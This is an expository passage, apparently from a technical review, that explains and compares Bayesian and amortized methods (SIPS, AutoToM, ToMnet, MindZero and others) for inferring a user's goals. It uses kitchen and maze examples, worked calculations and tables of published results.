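Seven of the ten particles now stand for drinks or soups that the user probably doesn't want, and extending them would waste planning. A common measure of this waste is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of a particle. It equals ten if all ten particles weigh the same and one if a single particle has all the weight. Here it is 4.4. When it falls below a threshold, such as half the number of particles, the program resamples by drawing ten new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights. On average, eight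 of the new particles will stand for coffee, and about 80% of the time none will stand for soup.

Rejuvenation repairs some of the damage. The program proposes a change to a particle, such as replacing coffee with soup, and accepts it with probability min(1, α), where

α = P(observations | new guess) / P(observations | old guess) × Q(old guess) / Q(new guess)

Q is the probability that the program proposes a given guess. Suppose the user takes out a stock cube, so that soup explains her actions 20 times as well as coffee, and the program proposes soup twice as often as coffee. Then α is 20 × ½ = 10, and the program always accepts the change from coffee to soup. If soup explained her actions only half as well as coffee, α would be ¼ and the program would accept the change one time in four. The Q terms keep the program from favoring a guess merely because it proposes that guess often.

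### Users who plan a few steps at a time

Most of the computation goes into extending the plans. If every particle needed a complete plan for making dinner, computing plans for ten particles could take longer than the user does. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by assuming that the user doesn't have a complete plan either. Its algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), models a person who looks a little way ahead, carries out a partial plan that leads to a promising state, and then plans again from there.

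The algorithm draws the length of each search at random. After examining a state, the imagined user continues with probability q, and the search ends once she has failed to continue r times. The researchers set r to 2 and q to 0.95, so the average search covers 2 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 38 states. Their keys-and-gems maze, which is related to the one LaBToM used, has about 100,000 states.

The search is a variant of A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. A* ranks each state by f, the cost of reaching it plus an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal, and always explores the state with the lowest f next. SIPS instead picks the next state with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ). A larger γ makes the planner more erratic and more likely to start in a poor direction.

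A particle needs a new search only when its plan runs out or doesn't cover the current situation. If the plan contains five actions, the program searches once and then looks up the next four. The plans rarely all run out at the same time, so only a few particles need a search at any given step.

Assuming short plans also makes it possible to infer a person's goal from a mistake. In one of the study's mazes, the player uses her only key on a door that brings her closer to the blue gem, without realizing that she needed to collect two other keys first. She can no longer reach the gem. Methods that assume people always achieve their goals can't explain this, but SIPS infers that she wanted the blue gem, since a short-sighted planner with that goal might well have used the key there. An assistant needs to make this kind of inference because people who need help are often about to make a mistake.

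SIPS puts the randomness in planning, while the softmax formula puts it in each action. Under softmax, a person may take a poor action at any step for no reason, so turning back can be another random mistake. In SIPS, a person who has a plan follows it, so turning back is strong evidence of a different plan. In one maze, a player picked up a key and then went back for a second one that she needed only for the blue gem. After she turned around, a softmax model continued to favor the yellow gem, while SIPS and human observers switched to blue. Over ten such sequences, SIPS correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgment, compared with 0.51 for the softmax model, although only eight people took part.

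### The 2020 run times

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues timed SIPS on four tasks. In the taxi task, a taxi takes a passenger across a small grid. In Block Words, someone stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In the intrusion task, a hacker with one of 20 goals attacks up to ten servers. The baseline computed an exact posterior over the goals, but first it had to estimate the best action from every state for each goal, which it did by working through randomly chosen states.

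| Task | Method | Start-up (seconds) | Each new step (seconds) | Average per step, including start-up (seconds) | Correct three quarters of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | SIPS | 13.0 | 1.80 | 2.55 | 67% |
| Taxi | Exact baseline | 2.2 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 92% |
| Keys and gems | SIPS | 3.3 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 74% |
| Keys and gems | Exact baseline | 3,326 | 0.12 | 154 | 33% |
| Block Words | SIPS | 20.8 | 2.46 | 4.15 | 91% |
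| Block Words | Exact baseline | 687 | 0.27 | 63.6 | 56% |
| Intrusion | SIPS | 375 | 6.60 | 28.0 | 87% |
| Intrusion | Exact baseline | 18,038 | 0.75 | 1,069 | 5% |

On the taxi task, which has only 125 states, the baseline was faster than SIPS and, later in the journey, more accurate. On the keys-and-gems maze, it spent 55 minutes preparing and still hadn't converged, so it gave each of the three gems a probability of one third throughout. The ratio of 154 seconds to 0.86 therefore compares SIPS with a baseline that failed on the task. It also spreads the start-up time over all the steps. After preparing, the baseline needed only 0.12 seconds for each new step, against 0.70 for SIPS. An assistant could accept a long start-up if its surroundings never changed, but a kitchen changes whenever people move things around.

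The table is weaker evidence for sampling than it seems, because SIPS saved time by planning in short stretches, which exact inference can also do. It still considered every goal, using ten particles for each, or thirty for the three gems. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* gives the computation for exact inference with a limited planner as proportional to G × B × T, for G goals, a planning budget of B per step, and T steps. LaBToM's exact calculation took about 20 seconds for 5,940 hypotheses, or 3.4 milliseconds each. With three gems and nothing else to infer, a designer today has no reason to sample. Sampling becomes attractive when G is in the hundreds or thousands.

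### Users who don't plan as the model assumes

SIPS models users as drawing their search budgets from a formula, which no real user does. To find out how much this matters, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran SIPS with fixed settings on people and on simulated players who planned in other ways. The figures below show how often SIPS's top guess about the player's goal was right three quarters of the way through a sequence. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time in the maze and 20% in Block Words.

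| Who produced the actions | Keys and gems | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated planner that matches the model | 73% | 87% |
| Planner that gives up sooner (q = 0.8) | 53% | 70% |
| Softmax agent | 58% | 82% |
| Perfect planner | 80% | 80% |
| Planner that estimates distances differently | 90% | 43% |
| Five human volunteers | 79% | 73% |

The two results for planners that estimate distance differently have opposite causes. In the maze, SIPS modeled players as judging distance as if there were no walls, but the simulated players used the length of the real route. They planned better than the model predicted, which made their goals easier to infer. In Block Words, the simulated players only counted how many goal conditions remained unmet, and they planned worse than the model predicted. Some of the drop to 43% comes from the behavior itself, since any observer would struggle to infer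 a goal from nearly random moves.

Users who plan well are therefore easy to help even if the model of them is wrong, but they also need the least help. The planner with q at 0.8 looks only about eight states ahead on average, and SIPS identified its goal in the maze barely half the time. The scores for the human volunteers are encouraging because nobody had fitted the model to them, but five people playing two games can't represent the users of a household robot.

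### Goals that nobody listed

SIPS still needs a finite list of goals, so it has the same trouble with the hot-water bottle as exact inference. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* extends it to goals that nobody has listed, using what the person has already achieved as a cue. People who boil water often make tea, so a boiled kettle suggests tea, while a boiled kettle and a towel might suggest a hot-water bottle. The designer supplies statistics about which subgoals go together, and the program uses them to complete the goal, much as a phone completes a word.

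Cues alone can mislead. In the study's version of Block Words, someone has stacked the letters "ink", and "pink" comes to mind. Then she puts a "t" on top of the "p". "Pink" is still a natural way to complete "ink", but a person who was spelling it wouldn't bury the letter she needed next. The program therefore checks each suggestion by inverse planning. After every action it

1. proposes N new goals from the cues,
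2. simulates what someone with each of those goals would have done from the beginning, and weights the goal by how well this fits the actual moves,
3. reweights the goals it was already tracking,
4. resamples the whole collection down to N and merges duplicates.

The weight in step 2 is the joint probability of the goal and everything observed, divided by the probability that the cues would suggest the goal. Suppose that, after the kettle, the program proposes tea seven times as often as a hot-water bottle, and that both goals have the same joint probability with the observations. Each tea particle then gets one seventh of the weight of a hot-water-bottle particle, so the two goals get equal total weight on average over many runs. The cues determine which goals the program considers, but they don't count as extra evidence for those goals.

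Sampling as the user acts saves a lot of planning when the vocabulary is large. The blocks in the study could spell between 145 and 807 English words, depending on the scenario. Exact inference over 807 words and ten actions takes 8,070 updates to the simulated plans. With two particles, the program needs at most 128 updates, even though it has to simulate each new goal from the first action. With 50 particles it needs up to 3,200, so the saving is much smaller.

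One hundred people played the game and typed in their guesses as the tower grew. Their guesses overlapped most with the combined method's, which scored between 0.33 and 0.36 on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. Exact inference scored 0.31, and cues without inverse planning scored 0.30 to 0.32. These differences are small, and the accuracy results are clearer. The combined method was about as accurate as exact inference overall, and considerably more accurate than cues alone in scenarios like the "pink" one.

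The version with only two particles resembled people most closely, partly because it made the same mistakes. In one scenario, the early moves suggested "atom" or "custom" but were made only to reach other blocks. Both the people and the program kept favoring those words for too long. Psychologists have good reason to want a model that reproduces these mistakes, but a designer would prefer the assistant to recover faster and could use more particles to achieve that.

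The method also depends on having statistics that cover what the user does. Someone boiling water to loosen a jar lid may have a goal that the cues almost never suggest, so the program will divide its probability among wrong goals.

### Adding what the user says

Users also talk, and an instruction can enter the same calculation as an action. Cooperative language-guided inverse plan search, a 2024 extension of SIPS, treats the person as someone who has a joint plan for herself and the assistant and mentions part of it. The probability of a goal is then

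P(g | a, u) ∝ P(g) × P(a | g) × P(u | plan for g)

where a is what she has done and u is what she has said. A planner supplies the probability of the actions. A language model supplies the last factor by estimating how likely someone with that plan would be to use those words.

Suppose the user fills the kettle and then says "Can you get me the pot?" The kitchen has a teapot, a coffee pot and a soup pot, so the robot can't tell from the words alone which one to fetch. After the kettle, the probabilities were 0.61 for tea, 0.31 for coffee and 0.08 for soup. Suppose the language model gives the sentence a probability of 0.3 under the tea plan, 0.1 under the coffee plan (this user normally filters coffee straight into a mug) and 0.6 under the soup plan. The new probabilities are 0.70 for tea, 0.12 for coffee and 0.18 for soup, so the teapot is the best choice.

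The assistant picks the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals it still considers possible, rather than acting only on the most probable one. If the robot can carry two pots as easily as one, bringing the teapot and the soup pot gives it an 88% chance of avoiding a second trip.

In the keys-and-gems maze and a simulated household, the method clearly outperformed inverse planning from actions alone, a language model that followed instructions literally, and GPT-4V. GPT-4V is a 2023 model, so the comparison with inverse planning is more informative now. It supports the modest claim that an assistant should use both actions and instructions as evidence.

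### Language models that propose and score hypotheses

SIPS and its extensions need a formal description of the world, with rules for what each action requires and changes. People can write one for a maze, but few would try to write one for an office or a marriage. The description is used to suggest hypotheses and estimate how well each explains what someone did, and a language model can do both instead. A hypothesis in a particle filter can be a formal goal, a sentence, or a short program that reproduces the user's habits.

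Kim, Sclar and colleagues introduced ThoughtTracing in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*. A language model generates hypotheses about a person's mental state and weights them by what it observes, much as a particle filter does. The researchers wanted a way to make models reason well about questions such as what someone was thinking, where no rule can verify the answer and a model can't check it as it would a proof or a piece of code.

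*AutoToM* (2025) adds a decision about how much to model. Some questions about a person depend only on her goal. Others depend on what she saw and what she concluded from it, and modeling all of that for every question is expensive. The system starts with as little as possible and adds to it only while it remains uncertain:

1. A language model extracts the events, actions and statements from the story and puts them on a timeline.
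2. It proposes a minimal model, which covers only the latest moment and the mental states that the question directly requires.
3. It suggests a few values for each unknown, such as "she thinks the roses are fresh", and the system drops those with a very low likelihood.
4. It estimates the remaining probabilities one at a time, and the system combines them by Bayes' rule into a posterior for the answer.
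5. If the result isn't good enough, the system adds another kind of mental state or goes one moment further back, whichever helps more, and repeats the inference.

The loop stops when the utility U = −H − α|M| rises above −0.693, the threshold for "good enough." H is the entropy of the posterior over the answers, −Σ p × ln p, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and 0.693 when two answers have probability 0.5 each. |M| is the number of hidden mental variables in the model, and α is a small penalty for each, set at 0.02.

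In one worked example, a florist called Kavya sees a batch of fresh roses. Without her knowledge, a monkey gets into the shop and damages them, and she then arranges them in a bouquet. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. The first model includes only what she observed and believed. It leaves open whether she saw the damage, so it gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and U = −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733. The system then adds her goal, a beautiful bouquet, and her action, using the roses. Someone with that goal wouldn't knowingly use damaged flowers, so the probability that she thinks they are fresh rises to 0.97, U rises to −0.195, and the loop stops.

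That threshold is lenient. With three hidden variables, as in the final model of Kavya, the system will accept a two-way answer once one side reaches a probability of about 0.67. This may be adequate for a quiz, but a designer who wanted to prevent serious mistakes would set a higher threshold and run more rounds. The utility also measures only confidence, so the process will stop after the first attempt if the model is confidently wrong.

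On five sets of theory-of-mind questions, *AutoToM* answered 82.4% correctly. GPT-4o, the language model inside it, answered 63.4% correctly when asked directly, and the reasoning model o3-mini answered 73.9%. *AutoToM*'s gain over GPT-4o was largest on questions about long household episodes, some on video, where it scored 83.0% and GPT-4o scored 44.0%. On questions about nested beliefs, o3-mini scored slightly higher than *AutoToM*, 75.0% to 72.5%. These models are now well behind the best, so the scores can't show whether *AutoToM*'s loop would still help a current model.

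An earlier version of the system, which averaged 80.9%, also came with a count of what each question cost. The researchers switched off parts of the loop in turn:

| Version of the loop | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Calls to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.9% | 11,300 | 30 |
| Considers only the latest moment | 68.7% | 7,200 | 17 |
| Considers every moment from the start | 78.0% | 21,600 | 50 |
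| Keeps unlikely hypotheses | 80.2% | 17,300 | 48 |

These numbers are some of the best evidence for the view that an assistant should compute only what the situation calls for. Dropping unlikely hypotheses saved about a third of the tokens without reducing accuracy. Going through the whole history nearly doubled the computation and made the answers slightly worse. The difference was greatest for the long household episodes, where the full history required 117 calls per question and the complete loop required 31. In one episode, a man looking for salmon searches the stove and four cabinets and is about to open the microwave. His last action is enough to show that he thinks the salmon might be in there, so the system leaves out the 22 earlier moments.

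### Whether sampling is too slow for live help

Thirty calls to a language model are far too many for a conversation. If each takes a second and they run one after another, the answer arrives after half a minute, but a medical phone agent has about half a second to respond. *MindZero*, which trains a model to do this reasoning more directly, lists inference fast enough for real-time assistance among the unsolved challenges.

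Defenders of sampling can answer that much of this work can run in parallel. Particles don't affect one another until the program resamples them, so thirty particles can run on thirty processors. Many of the language model's probability estimates can also run at the same time. But extra processors don't speed up steps that depend on earlier ones, such as the rounds in which *AutoToM* decides whether to expand its model.

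Another reply is that the assistant can compute while the user is busy. In the keys-and-gems maze, the three-second start-up could run while the user walks into the room, and each step then takes an average of 0.70 seconds, less time than most people need to fill a kettle. But that average can include some long waits. When the user does something that few particles predicted, the program has to resample and then replan for many particles at once, so it is slowest after unexpected actions. The published times leave out part of this delay because the researchers measured them with rejuvenation switched off.

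A smaller language model might make each estimate faster. Zhang et al. (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-Step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, trained small models to estimate the likelihoods in this kind of inference and used them to steer models with up to 405 billion parameters. This improved accuracy by 4.6% over the best earlier methods. The largest model doesn't need to be trained, but it still has to run, so the approach improves accuracy more than speed.

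The most practical reply is that the assistant can help before it finishes inferring the user's goal. A particle filter has a usable estimate after every action, and many forms of help serve several goals. After the user handles the kettle, the robot can't tell whether she wants tea or coffee, but it can already fetch a cup, which has a 0.92 probability of being useful. By the time it comes back, she may have taken out the filter paper, which would suggest coffee. This works for robots and for software agents that can prepare several options in the background. But a voice assistant has to commit to a particular sentence, so it needs either very few particles or a trained network that immediately proposes good ones.

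## The case for training a network to infer in one pass

A particle filter keeps almost none of its work from one day to the next. A robot that works out on Monday how someone would make coffee, so that it can recognize what the user is doing, has to work it out again on Tuesday for the same user in the same kitchen. Supporters of amortized inference would rather do this planning once, during training. The name comes from accounting, where a firm amortizes an expensive machine by spreading its cost over the years it is used.

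### When training pays for itself

Suppose training takes T units of computation, and each later inference takes c_slow units with the slow method or c_fast with the trained network. After n inferences, the slow method has used n × c_slow and the network has used T + n × c_fast. The totals are equal when

n = T / (c_slow − c_fast)

and the network is ahead from then on.

The kitchen robot's exact calculation took 31 seconds per action when every hypothesis needed its own planning run, and half a second when hypotheses could share runs. Suppose a network takes 10 milliseconds per action, and training it takes 100 hours (360,000 seconds) on the same processor. The time saved would equal the training time after about 11,600 actions if the network replaced the 31-second calculation, and after about 735,000 if it replaced the half-second one. In a home where the robot interprets a thousand actions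 a day, that would take 12 days in the first case and two years in the second. If ten thousand such homes shared the network, they would together reach 735,000 actions in less than two hours.

In a single home, a network is therefore unlikely to use less total computation than a clever exact method, but a network that serves enough people will use less than almost any slow method. Each retraining adds another T to the network's total, for example when the robot moves to a different kind of kitchen or the users turn out to differ from the simulated ones. In one home, a network retrained every month would always use more total computation than the half-second calculation.

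The formula counts computation but not delay. A network may be worth training even if it never saves as much computation as its training used, because the slow method's answer may come too late to be useful. The comparison also assumes both methods give equally good answers.

### Learning from simulated people

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) introduced ToMnet, a network that learns to model other agents by watching them. They chose a network for its speed, because an observer has to keep up with an agent it has just encountered. One part of ToMnet summarizes the agent's behavior in past episodes as a rough description of its character. A second summarizes what the agent has done so far in the current episode, and a third combines the two summaries to predict the agent's next action.

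In the simplest experiment, each agent moved around a grid with fixed probabilities of going up, down, left or right, or staying put. Some populations consisted of creatures of habit that nearly always made the same move, and others of agents that varied their moves. The researchers drew each agent's probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α is small for creatures of habit. If an agent has made the same move in all k of the episodes observed so far, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it will make that move again as

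(k + α) / (k + 5α)

Before any observation, the optimal predicted probability is 0.2 for each of the five moves. With α at 0.01, observing a move once raises its probability to 0.96. With α at 3, one observation raises it only to 0.25, and five identical ones to 0.40. ToMnet came close to the optimal predictions without anyone giving it the formula or the value of α. It had learned from a thousand sample agents how much one move reveals about an agent in that population.

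Later experiments used agents that could see only part of their surroundings. ToMnet passed a version of the Sally–Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether children understand that someone who missed an event will hold an outdated belief. The researchers could also train ToMnet to output an agent's beliefs, because they could read the simulated agents' estimates of where objects were, which nobody can do with a person.

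Psychologists' models of real users are far more elaborate than these agents and much slower to run. One simulates the eye movements of someone looking for an item in a drop-down menu, given the limits of human vision and memory. A designer can set the user's characteristics and simulate the resulting behavior, but there is no formula for inferring the characteristics from the behavior. An earlier team gave several methods 700 hours of processor time each for a single inference with this model, and thought it likely that none had converged.

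In *Differentiable User Models* (2023), Hämäläinen, Çelikok and Kaski avoided the slow inference by running the simulator only forwards. Their program draws a random user and menu, simulates the search, and trains the network to predict the rest of the search from part of it. Labeling a thousand simulated users with the slow method would have taken 700 processor-hours each, or 80 years in total on one processor. By the break-even rule, any training run shorter than 700 processor-hours saves computation from the first inference.

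Their best network, an attentive neural process, condenses the user's observed actions into a short description of the user. A second network uses the description to predict what she will do next. The amount of computation in these two steps doesn't depend on the complexity of the original simulator. A simulator ten times slower would make training take longer, but the assistant would respond as quickly as before.

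Hämäläinen and colleagues then built an assistant that watches a simulated user search one submenu and suggests which to open next.

| Assistant | Search time (seconds) | Time saved | Modeling time per action (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.77 | – | – |
| MAML | 4.09 | 14.3% | 1,175 |
| Reptile | 3.97 | 16.8% | 1,053 |
| Transformer | 2.92 | 38.8% | 1.1 |
| Attentive neural process | 2.59 | 45.7% | 8.5 |
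| Assistant that knows the target | 2.58 | 46.0% | – |

MAML and Reptile adapt to each user by training the network a little further during the interaction. This takes over a second, while the user acts about every 300 milliseconds, so their estimate of the user is always out of date. The neural process needs only a forward pass, with no further training. It did almost as well as an assistant that was given the answer, but the test conditions were ideal because the same kind of simulator produced both the training data and the test users.

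The network's advantage in predicting individual eye movements was smaller. After observing a user for nine episodes, it was right 95.5% of the time, compared with 92.1% for a baseline that treated all users alike and 97.0% for the true model of each user. Most simulated users had settled on a few similar strategies, so there was little to learn about any one of them.

A network trained on a faulty simulator does worse. When Hämäläinen and colleagues used a simulator that sent about 35% of eye movements to the wrong place at random, accuracy after nine episodes fell from 95.5% to 86.5%. Mixing in data from the true population raised accuracy again. The faulty simulator helped only when fewer than 200 true users were available for training. Random errors are a mild fault because they partly cancel out over many examples. A simulator that always assumed people read menus from the top would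 consistently bias the network in one direction. The researchers left such systematic biases to later work.

The network's description of the user is also a list of numbers with no agreed meaning. The network can use the list to predict that she will look at the third item, but the list doesn't include an explicit goal or belief that an engineer could check.

### Correcting a network that is usually wrong

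A trained network doesn't have to give the final answer. Jha, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-Agent Reasoning*, use networks to suggest hypotheses and a planner to weight them. The weights work as they did for the cues in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*:

w = P(hypothesis and observations) / Q(hypothesis | observations)

where Q is the probability that the network suggests the hypothesis.

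Suppose that, after the kettle and the filter paper, a network gives tea a probability of 0.3, coffee 0.6 and soup 0.1. The exact posterior probabilities are 0.16, 0.82 and 0.02, so the network's estimates are quite inaccurate. If ten particles follow the network's proportions exactly, their weights correct the error.

| | Tea | Coffee | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Prior × both likelihoods | 0.015 | 0.075 | 0.002 |
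| Weight of each particle | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.02 |
| Total weight | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Corrected probability | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.02 |

A real sample of ten particles would be less tidy, but the estimate approaches the exact posterior as the number of particles grows. But if the network never proposes a goal, the weights can't give that goal any probability.

Jha and colleagues train each network to minimize the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior to the network's output. They don't need to compute the exact posterior for each training episode. The true goal is known in a simulation, so they can train the network to lower its average log score on that goal instead. This is equivalent because the average log score and the average divergence differ only by a constant that doesn't depend on the network.

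The method was tested on beliefs about other people's goals, where listing every hypothesis is slowest. In one game, Alice wants to put two of ten blocks next to each other, which gives 45 possible goals. Bob wants either to help or to hinder her, but he first has to infer which blocks she wants. To infer Bob's intention, an observer therefore has to consider what Bob thinks Alice is doing. With two possible intentions for Bob, there are 90 hypotheses.

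With only six particles, the method was about as accurate as exact inference over all 90 hypotheses. The network that suggested Alice's goals was right only about 17% of the time, which is poor for a final answer but far better than the 2% expected from random guessing among 45 goals. That was enough to direct the planner to the right few goals. Accuracy was much lower when the researchers replaced the network with uniformly random suggestions. ToMnet, trained to predict Bob's goal directly, also did poorly.

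Six particles were enough to pick Bob's more likely intention, and accuracy had leveled off by then, but the divergence from the exact posterior kept falling as the researchers added more. An assistant that only needs the best guess could therefore stop at six, while one that uses the probability to decide whether to act at all has a reason to use more.

In a second test, three simulated cars met at a junction where buildings and other cars blocked the drivers' views. A driver who infers that another driver hasn't seen a nearby car should honk. Inference with nine particles predicted the drivers' actions about as well as exact inference, which needed 72. ToMnet never correctly predicted that a driver would honk.

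Each additional level of nesting requires one more network, so a designer could in principle train for "she thinks that he thinks that she thinks" without multiplying the hypotheses at every level. Jha and colleagues went only as far as an observer's inference about Bob's inference about Alice. They also used exact inference to generate Bob's behavior for the training episodes, which moved much of the slow calculation into training.

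This hybrid still runs a planner while the user waits. After each action, it also draws new particles and weights them against the whole history. The researchers found that this works better than carrying particles forward, because the network's suggestions improve as it receives more of the episode. Checking six hypotheses takes much less time than checking 90, but if each check takes a second, the assistant is still too slow for conversation.

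### Training without knowing what anyone was thinking

Simulated users come with known goals and beliefs. A recording of a real person shows only what she did, and asking her afterwards what she believed at each step would be slow and unreliable. *MindZero* trains a language model on recorded actions alone, in the following steps:

1. The model reads what the person has done so far and writes down N hypotheses about her mental state, with probabilities q₁ to q_N that add up to 1.
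2. A scorer estimates how likely the actions are under each hypothesis, P(a | mᵢ), and how plausible the hypothesis was to begin with, P(mᵢ). In a grid game, the scorer is a planner with a uniform prior. In a simulated household, it is a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B.
3. The model receives the reward R = Σ qᵢ × ln(P(a | mᵢ) × P(mᵢ)) − Σ qᵢ × ln qᵢ.
4. A reinforcement-learning method called GRPO compares 32 answers to the same prompt and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely in future.

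The first sum in the reward favors hypotheses that explain the actions and were plausible beforehand. The second term, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the answer, so it favors spreading probability over several hypotheses.

The formula follows from asking how far the model's answer q is from the exact posterior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

KL = Σ q(m) × ln(q(m) / P(m | a))

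Bayes' rule says that P(m | a) = P(a | m) × P(m) / P(a). Substituting this into the divergence gives

KL = Σ q(m) × ln q(m) − Σ q(m) × ln(P(a | m) × P(m)) + ln P(a)

The first two terms are −R, so R = ln P(a) − KL. P(a), the overall probability of the actions, doesn't depend on the model's answer, so increasing the reward R reduces the divergence by the same amount, even though nobody has computed the exact posterior. Because a divergence is never negative, R can't exceed ln P(a). Statisticians call P(a) the evidence and R the evidence lower bound.

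In the kitchen, the three products of prior and likelihoods are 0.015, 0.075 and 0.002. They add up to 0.092, so the highest possible reward is ln 0.092, or −2.386.

| Answer (tea, coffee, soup) | Explanation and prior | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior (0.16, 0.82, 0.02) | −2.931 | 0.545 | −2.386 |
| Hasty approximation (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) | −2.659 | 0.154 | −2.505 |
| Coffee only (0, 1, 0) | −2.590 | 0 | −2.590 |

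The exact posterior ranks first with the entropy term, but the ranking is reversed without it. The first column alone is highest for "coffee only", so a model trained on that column would learn to commit to the most probable hypothesis, however weak the evidence.

The table also shows that ruling out tea and soup lowers the reward by only 0.204, although the user wants one of them on about 18% of such mornings. Jha and colleagues measure the divergence in the other direction, from the exact posterior to the network, so the penalty for ruling out a possible goal is infinite.

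The bound holds only if the listed hypotheses are distinct. If a model wrote "coffee" ten times and gave each copy a probability of 0.1, the entropy would be 2.303 and the reward would be −0.287, far above the supposed maximum. The household prompt calls for varied goals, but a designer using this reward should also merge duplicates before scoring.

The trained model can be only as good as its scorer. If the scorer associates filter paper with coffee, the model will learn to predict coffee even for a user who lines her tea strainer with it. One set of weights also has to handle every situation, so the model's answer in a particular situation may be worse than if it had been trained for that situation alone. Researchers call this difference the amortization gap.

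The same bound can train models of several beliefs at once. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (Chen, Cova and colleagues, 2026) applies it to records of real disaster evacuations. The model gives each person a set of yes-or-no beliefs, such as "my home is in danger", which can strengthen or weaken one another and change as news arrives. A second network estimates the beliefs from what the person saw and did, and the researchers train both networks to explain the recorded actions without any labels for the beliefs. The model predicted people's actions better than earlier methods did. For speed, the second network estimates each belief separately, even though the beliefs interact in the main model, so training without labels relies on a simplified posterior.

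### What MindZero was tested on

In the main household test, a simulated person in an apartment sets the table, loads the fridge or dishwasher, or prepares food, while a helper tries to infer the goal and fetch the right things. After each step, the language model proposes ten goals with probabilities, and a planner chooses how to help. Speedup is the time the person needs alone divided by the time with help, minus 1, so a speedup of 19.1% means finishing in 84% of the time the person needs alone.

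| Model inferring the goal | Speedup | Computation (trillions of operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Random goals | −2.2% | – |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 2.3% | 213.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% | undisclosed |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3% | 1,101.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% | undisclosed |
| *MindZero*, trained from Qwen3-4B | 19.1% | 201.2 |
| The same, without the prior | 17.0% | 200.5 |
| The same, with a single hypothesis | 10.3% | 132.6 |
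| The same, without the entropy term | 5.2% | 245.1 |

Training turned a four-billion-parameter model from nearly useless into the best in the table without increasing the computation it needs in use. It also did better than Qwen3-235B, the much larger model that scored its hypotheses during training. Its 1.4-point lead over Gemini-3-Flash means little, though, because there were only 16 test episodes. One of the two test apartments also appears in the researchers' list of training apartments, although they describe the two sets as different.

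The last three rows are the best evidence that the probabilities matter. Removing the entropy term eliminated most of the benefit, as the kitchen arithmetic would suggest. Using a single hypothesis cut computation by a third but roughly halved the speedup, because the helper committed too early in the episode. The prior mattered least. It mainly prevents the model from proposing that the person wants every object in the apartment, a goal that would explain almost anything she picked up.

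The method did not work with every model. Llama-3.2-3B couldn't write its hypotheses in the required format, so the researchers first trained it on answers from a larger Llama model. It seems to have copied the poor quality of those answers along with their format. Its speedup after the full training was only 4.3%.

In the grid game, the trained four-billion-parameter model achieved a speedup of 23.0%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash achieved none. Their predictions changed so often that the helper kept turning around and never picked anything up. But the comparison was uneven, because only the trained model's prompt explained that the person always goes to the nearer object first and required the model to list the objects in that order.

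Twelve students at Johns Hopkins University then took the place of the simulated person. Each did four household tasks through a computer interface, and the researchers compared working alone with working with each of three helpers. The average speedup was 2.6% with the untrained Qwen3-4B, 19.7% with *MindZero* and 23.4% with Gemini-3-Flash. A helper that guesses badly can be worse than no helper. In one task, people needed 47 steps alone, 58 with the untrained model and 44 with *MindZero*.

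The difference between the trained model and Gemini-3-Flash was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), but this is only weak evidence that they are equally good. The published standard errors and p-value match a calculation that uses only each helper's average speedup on each of the four tasks. Based on those averages, a 95% confidence interval for Gemini's advantage runs from about −11 to +19 percentage points. The trained model's improvement over the untrained model is more convincing because it appeared in all four tasks.

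None of these experiments compares a trained network with slow inference in live assistance. In the assistance tests, the researchers left out *AutoToM* and ThoughtTracing because both were too slow, and ran the large models without extended thinking. But a household robot with two minutes to spare could use any of these methods. The results therefore show that training greatly improves a fast model, but not whether a slower one would have helped more when the user could wait.

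The question-answering tests included the slow methods. On household questions, *MindZero* with Qwen3-4B answered 72.7% correctly, using 13.1 trillion operations per question. *AutoToM* with the same model reached 54.7% using 177.5 trillion, and ThoughtTracing 54.5% using 291.2 trillion. *AutoToM* with Gemini-3-Flash scored highest, at 80.2%, compared with 77.8% for the best trained model. The trained models had an advantage over the slow methods because they were trained on questions built from the benchmark's own training episodes.

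The published settings allow a rough estimate of the break-even point. The model answered 4,866 training questions 32 times in each of 20 passes, or about 3.1 million answers in total. Writing an answer takes about 13 trillion operations, and learning from it takes perhaps three times as many. Scoring an answer adds almost nothing if the program can reuse earlier scores, but about 160 trillion operations if the large model has to read each answer twice. Dividing the total for all the answers by the 164 trillion operations saved per question gives a break-even point of between one and four million questions. A service with a million daily users would reach that number within a week, though no single household would.

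The trained model also takes time, because it writes its answer one token at a time, and ten household goals with their objects and quantities make a long answer. If each goal takes 50 tokens, then at the two milliseconds per token that *Exstill* estimates for a small model, the list takes one second. That is fast enough for fetching plates but twice as long as a medical phone agent can take.

### Goals too numerous to list

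Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are too many possible houses to list, and a few dozen sampled houses would almost certainly all be wrong in detail.

Their network instead predicts what kind of block belongs in each place. With 1,100 places and ten kinds of block, counting air as one, this takes 11,000 probabilities. The drawback is that the network predicts each place separately. If the walls will be either all brick or all wood, it can give every wall block an even chance of being brick, but it can't represent that the blocks will match. Once the player has placed the first brick, the network can update all of these probabilities.

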